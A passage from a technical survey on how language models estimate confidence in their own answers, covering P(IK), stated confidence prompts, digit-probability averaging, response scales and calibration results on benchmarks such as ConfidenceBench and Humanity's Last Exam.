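Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting itself, that advantage may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, and found no special insight. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that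 model better (average correlation 0.28) than the model predicted itself (0.19).

A P(IK) score that only reflects how hard a question is can still be used to send easy questions to a cheap model or hard ones to a person. Choosing between two equally good models depends on the model-specific part of the score, because it requires predicting which of them can answer a given question.

### Asking a model whether it will succeed

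A trained P(IK) is fitted to a record of one model's right and wrong answers. Asking the model "Do you know this?" uses no such record, so the reply isn't fitted to how often the model succeeds. On TriviaQA, Cencerrado and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for the trained P(IK) and 0.57 for asking the model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this ranking, but the Claude models improved with capability. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year old by late 2026.

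This test required turning reasoning off, because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before giving its prediction. Anyone who asks a reasoning model for its confidence "before answering" faces the same problem, since its stated confidence may be a judgment of an answer it has already found.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine contracts in a row and showed it its earlier results. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and they chose tasks so that the model could do half of them. A perfect predictor would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered, while a model that accepted every contract would break even. All the models remained overconfident, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts rather than because they got better at telling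 which tasks they would complete.

Longer tasks gave the models more information but didn't reliably improve their predictions. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by chance of success after submitting their work than after the first step. The test allowed reasoning, but the reasoning models did no better than the others.

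A model can also show that it doesn't know by declining to answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, wrote questions about things that don't exist and combined them with questions based on false premises. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model declined about 7% of each, while its chat version declined 25.5% and 10.1%, so post-training helped. Refusals are all or nothing, whereas with a P(IK) score a developer can choose how much risk to accept by moving the threshold.

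### Different uses of the name

Recent papers use "P(IK)" for several different quantities, so their results may not be comparable. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a small classifier on frozen activations as its P(IK) baseline. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire model, so a poor result for the small classifier doesn't show that their method would also do poorly.

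*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses "P(IK)" to mean the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct. This share is the label a P(IK) predictor is meant to match. Computing it requires the right answer, so it isn't available for a new question.

In the "self-accuracy" task from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the model estimates how often it will answer a question correctly, as in P(IK), but the prompt reveals the correct answer. The model therefore only has to predict how often it would give that answer. It could do this well and still be unable to tell whether it is about to make a mistake on a question whose answer it hasn't been given.

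## Asking the model to state its confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, since it needs neither training nor token probabilities. But the model writes the score as text, and it can change a great deal with the wording of the request.

A basic prompt looks like this:

```
Answer the question, then rate how likely your answer is to be correct.
Reply in exactly this format:
Answer: <a few words>
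Confidence: <whole number from 0 to 100>

Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
```

If the model writes 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is 0.90. In general, a reply of c on a scale from l to u becomes (c − l) / (u − l). The prompt asks for the answer before the confidence because models write from left to right. A confidence written before the answer can't refer to that particular answer, so it would be closer to P(IK).

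### Prompt choices

Tian and colleagues tried a wide range of prompts on GPT-3.5. These are the results on SciQ, the set of science questions:

| Prompt | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, one guess | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.744 |
| One reply, two guesses | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.766 |
| One reply, four guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.763 |
| Two turns, one guess | 0.340 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
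| Two turns, four guesses | 0.130 | 0.046 | 0.729 |
| Two turns, reasoning before one guess | 0.323 | 0.246 | 0.683 |
| Phrases, values from a survey | 0.166 | 0.087 | 0.703 |
| Phrases, values fitted to labels | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.674 |

Asking for the answer and the confidence in one reply takes a single call. Asking for the confidence in a second turn takes a second call, but the request can't influence the answer, and this method also works for an answer that already exists. When asked for one guess, GPT-3.5 had a lower ECE in one reply than in two turns on all three of Tian and colleagues' question sets.

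A third option is to paste the question and answer into a new conversation, so that the model can't see that it wrote the answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, call this self-probing. Of the five prompts they compared, self-probing gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over the basic prompt.

Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, makes the model produce alternatives, and considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. The researcher keeps the guess with the highest probability. On SciQ, ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. The prompt can also affect accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was right 22.8% of the time when it listed several guesses, 28% with the basic prompt and 80.3% when it reasoned first.

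Phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" may suit readers better than percentages, but the researcher has to turn them into numbers. Tian and colleagues first used the probabilities that 123 people gave for each phrase in a survey. They also tried using the share of answers with each phrase that were correct on a labelled set. The second method gave an ECE of 0.064, but because it uses labels, the fair comparison is with numerical confidence after temperature scaling, which also uses them. In that comparison, phrases had no advantage over the best numerical prompts.

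The confidence a reader infers from an answer's tone is different from the confidence the model states. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how confident other models' answers sounded and checked its ratings by hand. The models rarely hedged unless asked to, and their tone predicted accuracy considerably less well than the confidence they stated on a scale of 0 to 10.

Reasoning before the answer can lower ECE without improving the model's judgment of its answers. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, it reduced GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE fell because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed high. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and for GPT-3.5 that sum stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 on all five tasks, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-4 reached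 93.6% accuracy on GSM8K and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, although its scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues also asked models for their confidence in each reasoning step and multiplied the results. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Multiplying makes sense if each number is the model's confidence in a step given that the earlier steps are right, and if any wrong step makes the answer wrong. But it also penalises long solutions, and on GSM8K it gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.22, worse than the 0.10 it got by reasoning first and then stating a single confidence. Telling the model to be "confident" or "cautious" made almost no difference.

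Some replies contain no usable number. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that in pilot runs, about 8% of replies gave a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt didn't require a whole number. The study excluded replies that broke the required format. Excluding them is harmless if failures are random, but a model may break the format more often on hard questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the 900 questions where it gives a usable number and 40% of the 100 where it doesn't. Excluding the 100 raises its measured accuracy from 76% to 80% and makes it look less overconfident.

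It is safer to ask the model once more, give any remaining failures a value chosen in advance, and report how many there were. The parser must also be set to the right scale, since "1" means 1% on a scale of 0 to 100 but certainty on a scale of 0 to 1.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show that a language model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They tested the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on arithmetic, where its strengths differ so much from people's that it couldn't succeed by copying how people express confidence.

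"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" divided the training questions into types, such as additions with a certain number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. It then fine-tuned the model to write that accuracy as its confidence. If GPT-3 got 59% of a type right, every answer to a question of that type was labelled 59%, whether or not it was correct.

The training questions covered mainly addition and subtraction. One test set moved to multiplication and division, while the other asked questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number. Lin and colleagues compared stated numbers with answer-token probability, with a version of P(True) trained on correctness labels, and with a constant confidence that fitted the training questions. These are the Brier scores, which the paper prints as percentages:

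| Score | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated numbers clearly performed best on questions with many right answers. On multiplication and division, they performed worse than both methods based on token probabilities and no better than the constant baseline.

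The questions with many right answers were also much easier. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on them and 21% on the training questions, so a method that kept its low confidence from training would be badly underconfident. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than everything in that column except stated numbers. Answer-token probability was also at a disadvantage because it is split among the right answers.

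The advantage of stated numbers also depended on the training questions. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, stated numbers scored 0.363 on the questions with many right answers, barely better than the 0.374 for answer-token probability (lower is better).

To find out what GPT-3 had learned when it was trained to state its confidence in words, Lin and colleagues compared it with a simple predictor that used only the type of operation, the number of digits and the number format. On questions with many right answers, GPT-3 scored 0.290 and the predictor scored 0.297, where lower is better. GPT-3 had a clearer lead on multiplication and division, where it scored 0.127 and the predictor scored 0.177. These surface clues to difficulty therefore can't explain all of GPT-3's performance, but they may explain most of it on the questions with many right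 answers.

GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 labelled examples, provided that Lin and colleagues drew new examples for every question. With a fixed set, the model tended to copy the confidence stated in the last example.

### Asking chat models without training them

Tian and colleagues showed that post-trained chat models could state useful confidences without being trained to do so. On SciQ, GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.065 when it gave four guesses with probabilities, compared with 0.256 for the "label probability" baseline and 0.312 for the "Is True" baseline.

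This result doesn't show that stated confidence is better than token probabilities, because neither baseline used them. Many of the models' developers didn't provide them. The "Label probability" baseline measures agreement among ten sampled answers. The "Is True" baseline is a version of P(True) that estimates the probability of "True" by sampling the model's verdict.

Sampling makes P(True) much coarser. If a model assigns "True" a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all be "True" about 74% of the time, giving a score of 1. Scores of only 0 and 1 would also explain why this baseline's ECE and Brier score were identical after temperature scaling. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about P(True) calculated from token probabilities.

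Using stated confidence often barely improved the ranking of answers. On SciQ, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve for GPT-3.5 was 0.752 with sampled agreement and 0.763 with four guesses. For GPT-4, it was 0.820 and 0.815. For Claude 1, stated confidence was clearly worse, with an area of 0.667 compared with 0.786 for sampled agreement. The area also depends on accuracy, and different prompts can produce different answers, so these figures don't isolate the quality of the confidence scores.

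Results also varied by task and model. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, GPT-3.5 still had an ECE of 0.203 when asked for four guesses. Llama 2 improved less consistently than the GPT models.

### High scores and weak ranking

Xiong and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to give only an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, dates, counting, common sense, sports, law and ethics.

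Most confidence scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180, but its AUROC averaged only 0.627 and ranged from 0.52 on counting objects to 0.81 on GSM8K.

On some tasks, agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before each answer, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548 on GSM8K, while agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.927. Averaged over five tasks, using agreement raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised AUROC only from 0.598 to 0.608. The gain there was probably smaller because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong samples agree with each other, whereas wrong calculations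 can produce many different numbers.

Agreement and stated confidence can also be combined:

confidence = sum of stated confidences for this answer / sum of all stated confidences

Suppose three samples answer 42 with confidences of 90, 90 and 80, and two answer 40 with confidences of 70 and 60. Agreement on 42 is 3/5 = 0.60, and the confidence-weighted score is 260/390 = 0.67. For GPT-3.5, weighting raised the average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745 and lowered ECE from 0.187 to 0.148. But weighting isn't a safe default, because in a test with GPT-4 and several guesses per reply, it reduced AUROC on GSM8K from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance.

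Another method uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses. It gives each answer a probability P so that P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)) matches how often the model puts u above v. If the model puts u above v in eight lists out of ten, u should be four times as probable as v. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.069 with this method, compared with 0.120 with plain agreement, but AUROC hardly changed.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities, which Tian and colleagues' tables did not do. They used GPT-3, whose token probabilities they could read. With the prompt for several guesses, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.542 over five tasks, compared with 0.625 for the probability of the answer tokens. Neither result was good, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

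### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues recommend stated confidence, while Xiong and colleagues doubt that it is reliable. Much of the disagreement comes from their prompts. Tian and colleagues got their best results by asking the model for several guesses, while Xiong and colleagues' main results came from asking for one. When Tian and colleagues asked for one guess, they also found GPT-3.5 poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.234 on SciQ and 0.389 on TruthfulQA. Xiong and colleagues report 0.234 on business ethics and 0.260 on StrategyQA, and they also found that asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

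The tasks differed too. Tian and colleagues used only short factual questions and left open whether their results would hold for reasoning, while many of Xiong and colleagues' questions required calculation or professional knowledge.

The two groups also emphasise different metrics. Tian and colleagues mainly test whether stated confidence has a lower ECE than the alternatives, while Xiong and colleagues stress that its AUROC is close to chance. Stated confidence can have both a lower ECE and a near-chance AUROC, because ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination.

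The two papers' results for agreement between sampled answers are harder to compare, because Tian and colleagues sampled short answers without reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues had the model work through the problem again for every sample. Repeating the reasoning gave the model more opportunity to reach a different answer when it was unsure.

### Few distinct values

Later models still state only a few different confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence in each answer. It gave only eight different values, and more than half of its replies were 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and turning on reasoning didn't remove it.

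With so few values, a system has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. Merdjanovska and colleagues stress that reaching 98% accuracy would therefore require rejecting 39.7% of the answers. The example is fragile, though, because the lower threshold would have met that target if one more of the 667 answers it accepted had been correct.

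Ties can also distort the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its curve has only two points, an accuracy of 0.6 when it answers everything and, by convention, 1 when it answers nothing. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.8, as though the system could reject the wrong answers first. But it has to accept or reject all the tied answers together, so the correct area is 0.6, which a stepped curve gives.

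Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the published code of several earlier papers joins the points on the scoring curve with straight lines. In their own tests of Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when the points were joined with straight lines, but last when they were joined with steps.

### Reading the probabilities of the digits

A model that writes 95 may have been almost as likely to write 85. If the researcher can read token probabilities, averaging over the possible numbers keeps this information. Take a scale of single digits on which 9 stands for 90–100%, 8 for 80–90% and so on. Suppose the model puts 0.6 on "9", 0.3 on "8" and 0.1 on "5". Using the midpoint of each bin,

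confidence = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88

Greedy decoding would give 0.95. If the model rated the same answer many times at temperature 1, the average rating would approach the expected value, but computing the expected value directly takes only one call. If tokens other than the digits have some of the probability, the researcher first divides each digit's probability by the total for all the digits.

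Lin and colleagues used an early version of this method that averaged over the five most probable tokens. Averaging made little difference after they fine-tuned GPT-3, lowering the Brier score from 0.220 to 0.215 on questions with many right answers. It made a larger difference when they gave the model only a few examples.

For a scale of 0 to 100, Merdjanovska and colleagues add the expected values of the two digits:

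confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3 for the tens digit. It writes "9", then gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and "0" a probability of 0.2 for the units digit. Weighted by probability, the tens average 87 and the units average 4, so the result is 91%. This is an approximation, because the units probabilities apply only after a "9", and programming interfaces usually don't return those that would follow an "8". But the tens digit matters far more, and the exact value must lie between 89.8% and 92.5% whatever would have followed the "8".

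The formula applies when each digit is a separate token. If the tokenizer stores "95" as one token, the researcher can average over whole numbers instead. A reply of 100 needs its own rule because it has three digits.

These are the averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks. The areas are calculated under stepped curves, and cost is relative to asking for the answer alone.

| Score | Accuracy-coverage area | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
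|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Digit probabilities | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |

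Reading the digit probabilities gave the best AUROC and took no more compute than ordinary stated confidence. It produced at least 630 distinct values per task, compared with at most 12 before, which allows finer thresholds. But it hardly changed ECE, so it doesn't fix overconfidence. Asking for two guesses improved both AUROC and ECE and doesn't require token probabilities, but it took somewhat more compute.

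### Choosing a response scale

If models tend to give round numbers, a different scale might help. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100 on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On the 0–100 scale, each of their six main models gave one of its three most common numbers in 78% to 92% of replies.

They recommend a scale of 0 to 20, which gave the best results for every model. Averaged over the three question sets, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.05 on this scale and 0.08 on the 0–100 scale. But most of the improvement may come from how ECE groups the scores. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

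| Model | Scale | Ten bins of equal width | Ten bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The 0–20 scale lowers ECE by about 0.03 for both models when the bins have equal width, but the difference is only 0.003 when each bin holds the same number of answers.

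Dai and Wang's main evidence is a measure of discrimination called meta-d′. It compares how often right and wrong answers get a confidence above a threshold t:

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers above t) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers above t)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Across seven models, meta-d′ averaged 1.59 on the 0–20 scale and 1.51 on the 0–100 scale. The advantage of the 0–20 scale persisted for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick when Dai and Wang raised the sampling temperature. It also persisted for GPT-5.2 when they reworded the prompt.

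However, the same threshold requires a different minimum score on each scale. Dai and Wang used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. A score above 0.9 means at least 91 on the 0–100 scale, at least 19 on the 0–20 scale and a full 10 on the 0–10 scale. Some of the difference could therefore come from where the threshold falls among the numbers the model gives most often.

Dai and Wang's reported accuracies are another reason for caution. In their tables, GPT-5.2 solves only 78% of GSM8K problems, while the much older GPT-4 solved 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Merdjanovska and colleagues found little difference in accuracy-coverage area between 0–9 and 0–100 scales, though they didn't test 0–20. The 0–20 scale is therefore promising, but the result needs replication.

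The evidence against unusual scales is stronger. When Dai and Wang set the minimum at 60, the models kept choosing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16. On a scale of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. A reply of 50 on that scale would become a confidence of (50 − 3) / 35 = 1.34, so the parser has to check that a reply is in range before rescaling it.

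## Stated confidence in frontier and reasoning models

Most of the results above come from models that are old or small by late 2026 standards. Developers of newer models rarely publish calibration figures, so most of the evidence on those models comes from outside researchers.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, which they wrote themselves and keep private. There are 50 questions of each kind: spatial puzzles, calculations where one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

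Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1, giving a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the options. Refusals and unreadable replies counted as random answers with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of these, at 18.7%. Most refusals came on the word-recall questions, largely because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

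The last column below gives the baseline a(1 − a) for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy a.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
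| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
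| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score after rounding. Claude ranks first before rounding, but by much less than the variation between runs. Gemini was the most accurate model, which should have given it an advantage, as the constant baselines show. Claude's stated confidence improved on its constant baseline by 44% and Gemini's by 28%, so Claude's was more informative about which answers were right. Claude also had a lower smooth ECE, at 0.059 against Gemini's 0.115.

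ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the Brier scores with a "calibrated-random baseline", the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%:

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

The last five models in the table did worse than this baseline. Any of them could have lowered its Brier score by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, but three in four of its answers would then have been wrong. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.25 is also worse than the baseline. The constant in the last column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than their constants, Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and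 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The answer options may have contained clues, and the prompt's mention of 25 may have led the models to state that number.

The human tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the comparison with people is rough. ConfidenceBench also predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so its results may not apply to them.

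### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to reason briefly, answer and state their confidence. On average, the models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That average hides large differences between question sets. These are the results for five of the models on logic problems from the US law school admission test and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test:

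| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 71.4% | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points on the logic problems and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and they find it in people too. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. Part of the effect is unavoidable, because a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 points but underconfident by far more. The logic results are based on just 86 questions, because Michael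 and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a usable format.

The other sets cover science questions, true-or-false trivia, answers supplied for the model to judge, and a new test called LifeEval. On the supplied answers, 52% of which were correct, Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96% and o3's was 54%. The prompt told the models that they had written these answers themselves, which may have raised their confidence. Attributing answers to the model had that effect in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests of P(True).

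LifeEval varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached, guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculate the true probability from US life tables. For a guess k and a margin of r years,

P(correct) = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

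Here S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Each answer has a known probability of being right, so random variation in when people died can't explain the pattern.

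Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The two had similar ECEs, and stated confidence was slightly better in most cases. But the models had reasoned before answering, which, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, inflates the probability of the final letter. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well calibrated letter probabilities would be without reasoning.

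### Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration looks much worse on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The leaderboard reports a calibration error based on stated confidence, but it takes the root mean square of the gaps instead of their average:

calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

With the same bins, this calibration error is never smaller than ECE, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus the calibration error. The last column gives these upper limits.

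| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |

The first models tested had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. Rising accuracy alone would have reduced the calibration error, so the drop does not necessarily show better self-assessment. In late November 2026, no entry on the leaderboard had a calibration error below 20%. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its "xhigh" setting, but no calibration error.

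Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of only 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. The exam's difficulty explains some of the difference, and so does the way its organisers chose the questions. They considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on a set of questions chosen because it got them wrong. Newer models weren't used to choose the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

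Wrong reference answers would also make models look overconfident. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about the test, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this finding. The calibration errors are therefore best read as results for unusually hard questions, not as estimates of how overconfident the models are in ordinary use.

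### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Some of them seem to have memorised the life tables. A model judge rated 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses as showing strong evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses showed almost no such evidence, yet its ECE was 0.040. The reasoning and chat models also differ in age, size and developer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

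Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, paired six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. All models had to work out an answer, reason about their confidence and choose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

On six question sets, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. For example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.084 for its non-reasoning counterpart, with almost the same accuracy. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate but still better calibrated. The count of 33 may be unreliable, because the results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to three decimals on every question set, which is probably a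 copying error.

Yoon and colleagues then changed the reasoning itself. They stopped it after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration generally improved steadily in the reasoning models, but not in the others. They also gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B edited versions of its own reasoning:

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
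|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Of the three edits, removing alternatives and backtracking damaged calibration the most. This edit left only the steps that supported the final answer, so one would expect the model's confidence to rise. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends heavily on what the reasoning contains, but it doesn't establish that the original reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

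Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt, so the benefit doesn't require a model trained to reason at length. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

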